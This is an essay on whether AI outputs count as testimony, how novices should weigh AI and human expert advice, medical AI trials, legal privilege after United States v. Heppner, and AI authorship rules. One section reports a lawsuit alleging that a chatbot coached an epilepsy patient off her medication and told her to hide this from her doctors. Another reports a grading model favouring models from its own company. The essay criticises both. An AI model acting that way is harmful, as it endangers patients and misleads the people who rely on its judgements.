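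Lackey also objects that an assurance from an unreliable speaker justifies nothing. If a man tosses a coin to decide whether a mushroom is safe and then sincerely promises his neighbour that it is, the neighbour can blame him if he is wrong, but the promise doesn't make the mushroom any more likely to be safe. As Schmitt reconstructs it in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, Moran's position allows for such cases. Giving one's word turns an utterance into a reason for belief, but whether the reason is a good one depends on the speaker's sincerity and on whether he has taken proper care over the belief. This answers the objection by conceding most of it, since sincerity and care now determine how far the hearer should believe the claim.

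Moran's comparison with promising does not support the view much either. Schmitt notes that a careless promise to weed the garden is still binding, so the other party can hold the speaker to it. But if a speaker carelessly assures a hearer that it rained in Portland, the hearer can reproach him but has no good reason to believe that it rained.

The assurance view therefore does a poor job of explaining what makes beliefs likely to be true, but it explains accountability much better. If the ice cream shop turns out to be shut, Tom can say "you told me", but Evelyn cannot. In Hinchman's account, only the person told has this right of complaint.

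Accountability can also make a speaker more reliable. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, describe the philosopher Paul Faulkner's theory, in which a hearer expects the speaker to be honest partly because the hearer depends on her. A speaker who lets people down loses her reputation and the other benefits of being trusted. That risk gives her a motive to check before she speaks, so her guarantee is some evidence that she took care. The evidence is as good for Evelyn as for Tom, provided Evelyn realises that the friend was giving Tom a guarantee. It is weak if the speaker expects nobody to find out, or if he is as reckless as the man with the coin.

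### Whether AI systems make assertions

Many people already respond to chatbots as if they were speakers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026), a paper on AI testimony, points to users who argue with chatbots, get frustrated at evasive answers and cite the outputs in discussions. Companies encourage this by building systems that apologise and correct themselves in the first person. The paper's claim covers only ordinary conversation, because some researchers and developers treat every output as data to verify. These habits don't establish that chatbots are speakers, because people can be wrong about whether anyone is telling them something.

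Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two requirements for an entity to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which is roughly the function of matching how things are. A weather report has this function, unlike a line in a fairy tale. The entity must also be open to sanction by those it interacts with, because assertion is a social practice with norms, and such a practice needs some way of penalising those who break them.

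A base model, meaning a language model that has only had its initial training on a large body of text, fails the descriptive requirement because it is trained to predict how a text continues. It will tend to continue the opening of a chemistry textbook with true sentences and the opening of a flat-earth pamphlet with false ones, and in both cases it is doing what it was trained to do. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further towards a narrower goal. If that goal is correctness, or "groundedness" (keeping to what the supporting sources contain), being accurate becomes part of the outputs' function. Butlin and Viebahn accept that such models may meet the descriptive requirement, but argue that these models still cannot be sanctioned.

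Developers penalise wrong answers during training, but it is doubtful that this is a sanction in the relevant sense. Unless the model has something to lose, correcting its weights looks more like recalibrating a kitchen scale than reproaching a liar. The user who received the false answer usually cannot even correct the model. She can stop using the product, but the company bears that loss. The requirement that a speaker be open to sanction is not limited to humans, so a future system might meet it if it had a reputation of its own and a stake in that reputation.

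Butlin and Viebahn also point out that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, which are statements that one party produces but that count as another's assertions. A press officer who reads out a minister's statement makes a proxy assertion for the minister. If a shopkeeper sets up a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, the shopkeeper is telling customers when the shop is open, whether or not the chatbot can assert anything. Attribution becomes difficult when an output goes beyond what anyone meant to authorise, as the compensation offer did in the Hangzhou case. The law has its own rules about which outputs to attribute to a company.

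### The testimony gap

From the claim that machines cannot assert, Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a conclusion about what their readers may believe. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as an action by which the speaker undertakes to defend a claim with reasons. Their argument goes like this:

- To assert something is to take on a commitment for which others can call the speaker to account.
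- Only a being that others can hold morally responsible can take on such a commitment.
- Nobody can hold a machine morally responsible.
- So machines cannot assert or testify, and their outputs do not by themselves give anyone a reason for belief or action.
- An output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Brandom illustrates the link between asserting and acting with a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child does not grab a favourite toy and run, which shows that they do not really grasp the words. Sparrow and Flenady support the premise about moral responsibility by arguing that it makes sense to hold a being responsible only if it could feel remorse or suffer punishment. People recognise remorse and suffering in faces and bodies, they say, so nobody would know what remorse looked like in something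 shaped like a filing cabinet. They accept that this argument is controversial, and ask readers to agree only that machines are not full moral agents, whatever the reason.

They compare AI outputs with another of Brandom's examples, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener who knows about the training can infer that something red is nearby, just as he could from a photocell that responds to red light. But the parrot has not described anything, because it does not understand that a red thing is coloured or cannot also be green all over. When a person reports that something is red, others can adopt the claim itself and reason from it, and the person has to answer for it.

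A person can make a machine's output part of the practice of testimony by vouching for it. They need not be able to explain how the machine works. It may be enough that they have a record of sound judgement and have watched the machine over time and found it reliable. If somebody later disputes the output, "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a justification, and the person who vouched for it remains responsible. People may therefore hold someone responsible for claims they never made or could not check. Sparrow and Flenady think societies can only hide this problem, by deciding who is qualified to vouch for which machines and withdrawing that permission when the results are bad.

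Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion has a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form is that an output no human vouches for is "evidentially worthless". The parrot is a counterexample, since a listener who has noticed how regularly it squawks at red things does have evidence. They reply, in effect, that this listener is responsible for his own inference. But a reader who has tested an AI system and decided to rely on it is also responsible for her own inference, so she meets their condition without anyone else's help. The weaker form is that somebody must answer for relying on the output, and that person may be the reader herself. This is much easier to accept, but it concerns accountability and leaves open how likely the output is to be true.

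### Thermometers and loudspeakers

People get knowledge from thermometers, even though a thermometer can't vouch for its readings. Sparrow and Flenady answer that another person has nearly always vouched for the instrument already. This is often right, since most people who read a thermometer are relying on the manufacturer. But someone who finds an unlabelled thermometer and tests it in melting ice and boiling water can learn the temperature from it without taking anyone's word for its accuracy.

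A thermometer that gives a wrong reading does not betray its owner. In *Testimony and Trust*, Faulkner separates expecting that something will happen from expecting something of a person. People are disappointed when their predictions fail, but only someone they trusted can let them down. Álvarez and Espinosa argue that a speedometer's failure is no reason for resentment, whereas a health professional who misses a common disease deserves reproach. They conclude that AI outputs are not testimony, because testimony makes sense only among beings who live under shared social norms. They also do not accept "quasi-testimony", a middle category that the philosopher Ori Freiman proposed for conversational AI.

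Other philosophers think it is a mistake to restrict testimony to humans. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also finds Freiman's middle category unnecessary, but for the opposite reason. He considers the usual concept of testimony anthropocentric and is willing to call AI outputs testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, takes a more practical approach. Most definitions of testimony require the speaker to have communicative intentions, which present AI systems probably lack. The thesis proposes keeping these definitions but modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, to answer questions such as which systems to rely on.

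Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier argued for machine assertion by asking why an airport employee's loudspeaker announcement counts as an assertion but the same announcement by a computer does not. Passengers hear the same words and learn about the gate change in the same way. The example is persuasive about what passengers can learn, but less so about who is asserting, because the employee was already speaking for the airport. In both cases the airport tells passengers about the gate, and they can complain to it if they miss their flight, so proxy assertion explains the example without a computer that asserts.

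Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that machines cannot make assertions because they cannot be insincere. In his view, a machine whose output doesn't match its inner state has broken down, whereas a liar may be working normally. Álvarez and Espinosa rely on this argument, but language models have weakened it, because a model told to play a liar produces falsehoods without breaking down.

### Respect between speakers

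Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, grants that people may learn things from language models, perhaps as they do from a reliable clock or as monkeys do from one another's calls. But he denies that models transmit knowledge as people do when they give their word. He reserves "assertion" for that way of passing on knowledge, so counterexamples that rely on looser uses of the word do not affect his claim.

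Almotahari argues that a speaker in a good conversation has discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person is trying to find out and so to get things right for them. When two people are engaged in a joint project that depends on cooperation, respect from one creates a duty of respect in the other, who would otherwise be free-riding. This is why somebody who walks off while another person is mid-sentence owes an apology or an explanation. If a chatbot had discursive respect for its user, she would owe it respect in return. But she owes it nothing when she closes the browser tab while it is still generating an answer, so the chatbot lacks discursive respect and therefore cannot speak cooperatively or assert. Almotahari thinks the urge to be polite to chatbots comes from a kind of pretence, like the discomfort some players feel about harming animals in a video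 game.

The closed tab shows that users owe the chatbot nothing, but it does not show why. Almotahari's explanation is open to an objection. He suggests that people are owed discursive respect because disrespect can hurt them, for instance by making them feel small. A system with no feelings to hurt might still be consistently disposed to work out what a user needs and to get it right. It would then have the part of discursive respect that makes answers dependable, but not the part that creates duties towards it. Almotahari would say that this is no longer the human way of transmitting knowledge, which relies partly on the moral part. He may be right, but a user who only wants a correct answer does not need the human way.

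As further support, he notes that training teaches language models to produce plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. This describes base models well, but it is less accurate for models fine-tuned for correctness.

### A drug dose, with and without a pharmacist

Suppose a mother has a feverish child who weighs 12 kg, and the right dose of paracetamol is 15 mg per kilogram, or 180 mg. Her bottle of liquid paracetamol has 120 mg in every 5 ml. She asks a chatbot how much to give, and it correctly answers 7.5 ml. If she had the stronger liquid, with 250 mg in every 5 ml, the same 7.5 ml would contain 375 mg, about twice the right dose.

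Whether she should believe the answer depends on how often the system gets such questions right and on whether she told it the medicine's strength. If she has good evidence on both points, she can learn the dose from the chatbot much as she learned the child's temperature from a thermometer. She must have this evidence herself. If she had picked at random between an excellent app and a poor one, without knowing which was which, she would have no more reason to believe the excellent one. With either app, nobody has vouched for the dose. She may have a legal claim against the company if the answer is wrong, but the decision to rely on it was her own.

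She then shows the answer to a pharmacist, who asks what the child weighs, reads the label, works out the dose and tells her, "Seven and a half millilitres." The content is the same as before. But suppose that 950 of every 1,000 such chatbot answers are right, and that the pharmacist's check passes all the right answers and one in ten of the wrong ones. Parents then hear 950 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.5%. If the pharmacist had read the answer off her phone without checking it, he would have given her the same guarantee in the same words, but the error rate would still be 5%. She would have somebody to blame either way, but only the check made the dose safer. Pharmacists, unlike helpful neighbours, have a professional duty to make such checks.

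A father waiting in the queue overhears all this. He now has as much evidence as the mother that 7.5 ml is right for a 12 kg child with that bottle. But the pharmacist never asked about his child, so if he gives the same amount to a smaller child, he can't say the pharmacist misled him.

Now suppose the pharmacy puts the chatbot on its own website, under its own name, and no pharmacist checks the answers before parents read them. The pharmacy has adopted the answers in advance, so parents have somebody to hold to account. Adoption doesn't by itself reduce errors, although the prospect of complaints gives the pharmacy a motive to test the system. If the page also names a pharmacist who never agreed to it and cannot see the answers, parents may blame him for doses he had no chance to check, the injustice that worries Sparrow and Flenady. To adopt an output fairly, a person must be willing to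 answer for it and must have either checked it or seen good evidence of how accurate the system has been.

Reliability can be a reason to trust an AI system's answer without a human speaker. If careful testing showed that the chatbot made fewer dosing errors than pharmacists do, the mother could reasonably prefer its answer, even though nobody had vouched for that particular dose. But she would still need a person or a company to adopt the answer to have the guarantee, and to have somebody to blame if the dose was wrong.

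## Expert advice: competence, loyalty and duty

The mother with the feverish child heard the same dose from the chatbot and the pharmacist. If the pharmacist had said 4 ml instead, she would have had to decide which of them to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other. The novice could try to settle the question herself, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, points out that experts' training gives them a large advantage over her. She could instead judge the experts, for which Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments they offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

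Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) argues that these criteria work well for humans but cannot accurately account for language models. DuVall accepts, though, that a model can be a credible expert in limited circumstances. Whether the adviser is a person or a model, the novice wants a true answer and can't check the one she gets.

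### What a novice can go on

Experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only people in the field can tell whether they are true. But she can still see how each expert handles objections, and if one answers them all while the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Goldman also mentions quick, smooth replies as a weak sign of mastery, since a well-coached witness can manage them too. They are even weaker evidence from a chatbot, which answers almost any objection fluently within seconds. A chatbot's advantage is that a patient can ask it to explain each premise and give a source for as long as she likes, and then look up some of the sources.

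Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since an examining body certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental. AI systems also take professional examinations, but a pass is weaker evidence of their competence. A person who passes a medical exam has usually examined patients too, so the result is a sign of skills the exam did not test. A model's score may only show that it can answer that kind of question. A medical licence also imposes duties on its holder, and a board can revoke it.

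As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, against 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. An AI adviser has no salary to protect, but the company behind it wants to sell products and keep users. In *Credible LLMs*, a lecture on AI advisers, Löschke (2025) accordingly asks that they not nudge people towards a particular choice, tell them what they want to hear, or pretend to expertise they lack. Researchers can measure some biases directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model grading other models' answers overrated those models that were less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company.

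Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who can't judge answers in the field seems unable to judge past ones either. He answers that a statement only experts can judge at first may later become easy for anyone to check. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anybody there will be able to see. Likewise, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see whether the car runs after the repair. Goldman concedes that novices often have no access to such records, and a juror can't go out and research the expert witnesses.

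An AI adviser's competence is easier to check than a human's. Few patients know how often their own doctor gets a diagnosis wrong, whereas researchers can test an AI system on a thousand cases and publish its score. But the score applies only to one version of the system on one kind of task, and the company may replace that version without users noticing.

### Why agreement between models counts for less

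A novice might also ask several experts and go with the majority. Goldman shows when this works. Let H be a claim that two experts, X and Y, both believe. The strength of their joint support is the probability that both would believe H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would believe it if it were false. That ratio is a product of two others:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, not H)]

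The second ratio measures how much Y's agreement adds. If X is a guru and Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both terms are 1 and Y adds nothing. A follower who copies X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, also adds nothing, since 0.8/0.8 is 1. Y's agreement helps only if Y would sometimes have noticed X's mistake.

Language models often fail to catch each other's mistakes. On one leaderboard with 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

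Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models from rival companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models had to say which of two responses to a prompt was better, and each matched the reference answer 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 identical ones. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

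effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Suppose someone consults two models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1%, so an answer they agreed on would have a 99% chance of being correct. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are right about 86% of the time and both wrong about 6%, so their agreement raises the chance of a correct answer only from 90% to 93%.

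Part of the reason could be that some questions are hard for everybody. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured by how well a group of smaller models did, but the correlation among the leading models barely changed on their main dataset. They did not identify the cause.

Voting among models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user had no way of telling which one.

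Human experts share textbooks and teachers too, and Goldman thinks this kind of dependence is widespread. A second opinion is therefore more useful to a novice if it could be wrong in different ways from the first. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models. A patient who doubts a chatbot's answer will generally learn more from a pharmacist than from a second chatbot.

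### AI systems against clinicians

Anyone who rejects AI medical advice because of its error rate has to compare that rate with the available doctor's. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's research system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in a randomised, blinded study. Actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits by text chat. AMIE and a physician both handled each scenario, with access to the same clinical guidelines, and panels of three specialists rated their plans. The specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases after the first visit and 98% after the third, against 72% and 81% for the physicians. AMIE's plans were also more often free of significant errors at the third visit (98% against 89%).

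Medication questions were harder for both AMIE and the physicians. On multiple-choice questions that pharmacists had rated more difficult, AMIE scored 57.9% and the physicians 47.8%, even though both could look up drug information.

Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, ran 150 simulated consultations in Polish, in which each adviser had to decide what to ask the patient. Eight physicians, five specialists and three trainees, named the reference diagnosis first in 57% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did so in 74%, and the researchers' own product, Doctorina, in 82%. Reviewers rated the initial treatment poor or very poor in 26% of cases for the physicians and 5% for Opus. Goldman's fourth test applies to the 82%, because the company was evaluating its own product. It had less reason to overrate Opus, a possible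 competitor, although Opus was scored in a separate round of reviewing.

According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, comparisons of this type are scientifically invalid because text-only simulations test doctors in a format that favours the AI. Part of this criticism concerns studies that give doctors a finished case summary, which neither of these two did. But a doctor who can only type cannot press on a painful abdomen or notice that a patient looks grey, so the results are good evidence about advice by text message and weaker evidence about seeing a doctor in person.

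The results with real patients were less dramatic. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of primary care doctors, to work with or without advice from a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI help (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the help may have had no effect. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records did, however, find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

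In a smaller study at an American urgent care clinic, AMIE took patients' histories by chat before their appointments, while a human monitored the conversations for safety. ReachMD reports that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one eventually entered in the patient's chart in 90% of cases. The clinicians' management plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

On this evidence, current systems give medical advice by text that, in simulated cases, is at least as good as a typical primary care doctor's, so the general claim that AI advice is too inaccurate to consider is out of date. Nobody has yet shown that this advice makes real patients healthier.

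### Replacing one's own judgement, or weighing

In her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that when a novice finds an adviser who is much more reliable than she is, the adviser's belief should replace her own reasons on the question, not just be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. Her own reasons still count in deciding who is an authority, but after that she should set them aside, because she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

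Part of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose the adviser would answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the patient, on her own, would answer 60 correctly, with independent errors. They disagree on 42 questions, and the adviser is right on 36 of those. If the patient always follows the adviser, she gets 90 right. If she follows her own judgment on a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gains 2 correct answers and loses 12, so she gets 80 right.

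On the rival view, often called the total evidence view, the adviser's word is a strong reason that the patient should weigh with all the others. Its defenders can point out that a patient's disagreements are not random, since she may know, for example, that she reacted badly to a drug as a child. If such knowledge lets her pick out four of the six questions on which the adviser is wrong, and she makes one mistaken objection, she gets 93 right. Lackey adds that somebody whose own reasons have all been set aside has none left for rejecting an outrageous claim. A defender of Zagzebski may answer that an outrageous claim is a reason to stop treating the speaker as an authority. But the patient can recognise the claim as outrageous only by using the reasons that the speaker's word was supposed to replace.

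So weighing advice against your own judgment beats replacing your judgment with it only when you can tell which of your disagreements are justified, and the Kenyan trial suggests that even trained people find this difficult. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious alert. The experts rated 92% of its outputs as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed the advice completely in 195 cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716. In at least 521 of those 716 cases, the clinician must have rejected some or all of the advice.

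Löschke thinks that AI advice requires the total evidence view, whatever the right view of human experts is, because people keep meaningful control only if they weigh the advice with their other evidence. This is an argument about who should decide, so it would hold even if weighing made the decisions slightly worse. It is clearly strong for a patient, who is deciding about her own body. It is weaker for a clinician, whose patients are the ones harmed if she wrongly overrides the AI.

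### What a professional owes besides being right

Doctors and lawyers owe their clients loyalty, confidentiality and care as well as competence. Loyalty means putting the client's interests ahead of their own, and care includes asking the right questions and following up. A professional who fails in these duties may have to pay damages and can lose the licence to practise. Because none of this depends on the content of the advice, a chatbot's memo comes without these duties even if it matches a lawyer's word for word.

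In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, decided a case of almost exactly this kind. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, but he later shared the contents with them. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents, and his lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps prosecutors from obtaining communications between client and lawyer.

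The privilege covers communications between a client and an attorney that are confidential and whose purpose is legal advice. Rakoff held that the documents failed on at least two of these three requirements:

- Claude is not an attorney, and that alone was enough to defeat the claim. Rakoff quoted a legal scholar's view that privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline.
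- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to use them for training and to disclose them to third parties, including government authorities.
- Heppner did not consult Claude to obtain legal advice, which Rakoff thought was perhaps a closer question. The prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give such advice, and it had answered that it was not a lawyer.

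The ruling did not concern the quality of Claude's analysis, so a better model would not have helped Heppner. The third point also illustrates loyalty. The prosecution could not have questioned a defendant's lawyer about the work and used the answers against the client, but anyone can question a public chatbot.

The three requirements differ in how firmly they depend on the adviser's status. Only a change in the law could make Claude an attorney. Confidentiality depended on one company's policy at the time, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide what would happen with a non-public tool or a different policy. Rakoff also wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a skilled professional who acts as a lawyer's agent and falls within the privilege.

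Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected this because the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and no lawyer had asked for the documents. The same month, a federal court in Michigan ruled the other way in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a woman representing herself had used ChatGPT. The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, because someone without a lawyer is doing the lawyer's job.

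Commentators disagree about whether Rakoff was right. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats the chats as no more privileged than a Google search. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and say it threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. Their worry is serious, because privilege exists so that people can speak frankly when they need legal help, and a defendant who cannot afford much of a lawyer's time needs that too. But that is an argument for giving users a new protection, with matching duties for the company, rather than for pretending the chatbot is an attorney.

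### Therapy laws and a lawsuit over medical advice

Some American states have laws that distinguish between mental health advice from a licensed professional and advice from an AI. The Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The ban applies regardless of how good the AI's advice is. A Utah law from the same year lets companies run mental health chatbots, but requires them to tell users that they are talking to an AI and restricts how they can use users' health information, including for advertising.

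Illinois reserves therapy for people who already have a professional's duties, whereas Utah imposes some of those duties on the chatbot company. If the worry is that chatbots give bad therapy, an outright ban will become harder to defend as they improve. Better advice would not address the worry that nobody owes the user loyalty or confidentiality, but a law like Utah's partly addresses it.

A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, illustrates what users lack when nobody has those duties. Wan had controlled her epilepsy with medication for years. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026), her parents allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. In the suit, which they filed only in October 2026,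 they also argue that OpenAI set a hard limit to protect copyright but let users override its medical guidance.

If the allegations are true, the advice failed in two ways. The plan to stop the drug may have been incompetent, and a more accurate model might not have produced it. Telling a patient to deceive her doctors is disloyal, and it would have been wrong even if she had come to no harm. A neurologist who had agreed to the same 25-day plan would have had to ask about her history, warn her of the danger and arrange to see her again. These duties would have begun before anything went wrong, whereas Wan's parents are asking a court to decide after her death what OpenAI owed her.

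### Moral advice

Some philosophers think that deferring to an adviser on a moral question is defective even when the adviser is honest, loyal and right. In an example from Alison Hills's 2009 paper *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, is told that eating meat is wrong, and believes it. Her deference would not seem strange if she had asked the way to the station. Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), asked why the moral case seems so different.

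Hills's answer is that Eleanor lacks understanding. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she can't explain why or say whether the same goes for eggs or leather. Hills argues that a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and Eleanor doesn't have those reasons. On this view, a chatbot is no worse an adviser than the friend, because the problem is how Eleanor forms her belief.

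McGrath has also stressed that moral questions lack an independent check, which raises Goldman's problem of track records again. People can check a predicted eclipse by looking at the sky, but they have no similar way to check an adviser's view about eating meat. A novice therefore has much less evidence that anybody, human or machine, is a moral expert.

The case against deference has limits. Someone who knows he is prejudiced against the person he has to judge, or who has two minutes to decide, may act better by taking a wiser friend's word, even if he earns less credit for it. Most people who ask for advice want to hear considerations they have missed, which they can then assess for themselves, and a chatbot can supply these. DuVall denies that language models understand anything but accepts that they can be a powerful tool for improving a person's own understanding.

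In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 participants and found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with that adviser more often in future than with a human adviser.

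The two findings are compatible, because people can admire a piece of advice and still distrust the kind of adviser that gave it. Neither shows whether the advice was right, because participants' ratings are not the independent check that McGrath says is missing. High ratings also do not resolve Hills's concern, since well-written advice could either help Eleanor see the reasons for herself or make it easier for her to stop thinking, and the ratings do not show which.

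## Scientific authorship: credit and accountability

Doctors and lawyers owe duties to their clients partly because they hold a licence. Nobody needs a licence to publish research, so the duty to answer for a paper falls on the people who put their names in its byline. The byline also earns scientists credit for discoveries, which brings them jobs, grants and prizes. Journals therefore had to decide whether to list an AI system as an author if it drafted a paper or had its main idea, and most of those with a rule don't allow it.

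### The ICMJE and COPE rules

Many journals take their definition of an author from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group whose recommendations have spread well beyond medicine. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* gives four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them:

- making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data
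- drafting the work, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about its accuracy or integrity get a proper investigation and an answer

Everyone who meets the first criterion should have the chance to help draft and approve the paper, so a professor can't deny an assistant authorship by never showing her the draft. People who only raised money, supervised the group or improved the prose belong in the acknowledgements.

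The ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, a section of its 2026 recommendations, bars authors from listing or citing an AI system as an author. Humans are responsible for the accuracy of anything a tool generates and for crediting sources the tool may have used without attribution. They must also disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

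The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took the same position in February 2023. COPE holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work and, having no legal personality, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences. Oklahoma State University Library's *Publisher policies* quotes a passage stating that human authors remain fully responsible for the parts a tool produced and liable for any breach of publication ethics. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the rule also covers mathematics. There are exceptions, such as a Stanford conference that required authors to list an AI as first author (He and Bu, 2025, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*).

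### Must every author be able to answer for the paper?

The ICMJE and COPE rely on the same argument:

- Every author of a paper must be able to answer for it.
- An AI system cannot answer for anything.
- So an AI system cannot be an author.

If the first premise means that each author must be able to defend the whole paper, many scientific papers break it. The 2015 paper in which two teams at the CERN laboratory combined their measurements of the Higgs boson's mass has 5,154 authors, and none of them could explain every part of the experiment. A surgeon who writes a paper with a statistician has the same problem on a smaller scale.

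The ICMJE asks for something weaker. Authors must answer for their own parts, know which co-authors are responsible for the others, and have confidence in those people's integrity. It says that even in large groups, every member should meet all four criteria and have full confidence in the accuracy of everyone else's work, but it is hard to believe that all 5,154 people on a paper do. Readers of such a paper rely on somebody in the group being able to answer each question.

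Some authors cannot answer for their work because they died before it was published. Thomas Bayes died in 1761. His friend Richard Price found an essay on probability among his papers and sent it to the Royal Society, which published it in 1763. Price wrote an introduction and was the only person who could respond to critics, but Bayes is its author. Journals today also publish papers by researchers who died before publication, usually with a note and living co-authors.

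These cases suggest a weaker premise, that the people behind a paper must together be able to answer for all of it. That still rules out a paper with only an AI system behind it, but not one that an AI system co-authors with humans who accept responsibility for its part.

Defenders of the ban have two good replies. A researcher who dies before publication did the work with his reputation at stake, so unlike an AI system, he had a reason to be careful. And large collaborations work only because someone is responsible for each part. If an AI system is the one responsible for the third lemma, nobody will answer complaints about that lemma, and the human authors can blame the AI. The humans would have to take responsibility for the AI's part themselves, and listing it as an author would then only give it credit.

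Ghostwriting shows that being able to answer for a paper is not enough for authorship either. When a drug company's writer drafts an article and a professor signs it, readers can hold the professor to account, but he may not have made a contribution that meets the ICMJE's first criterion. The ICMJE recommends crediting people who only helped with the writing in the acknowledgements. A ghostwriter who also designed the study or interpreted the results should have had the chance to be an author, and leaving her out hides who shaped the paper.

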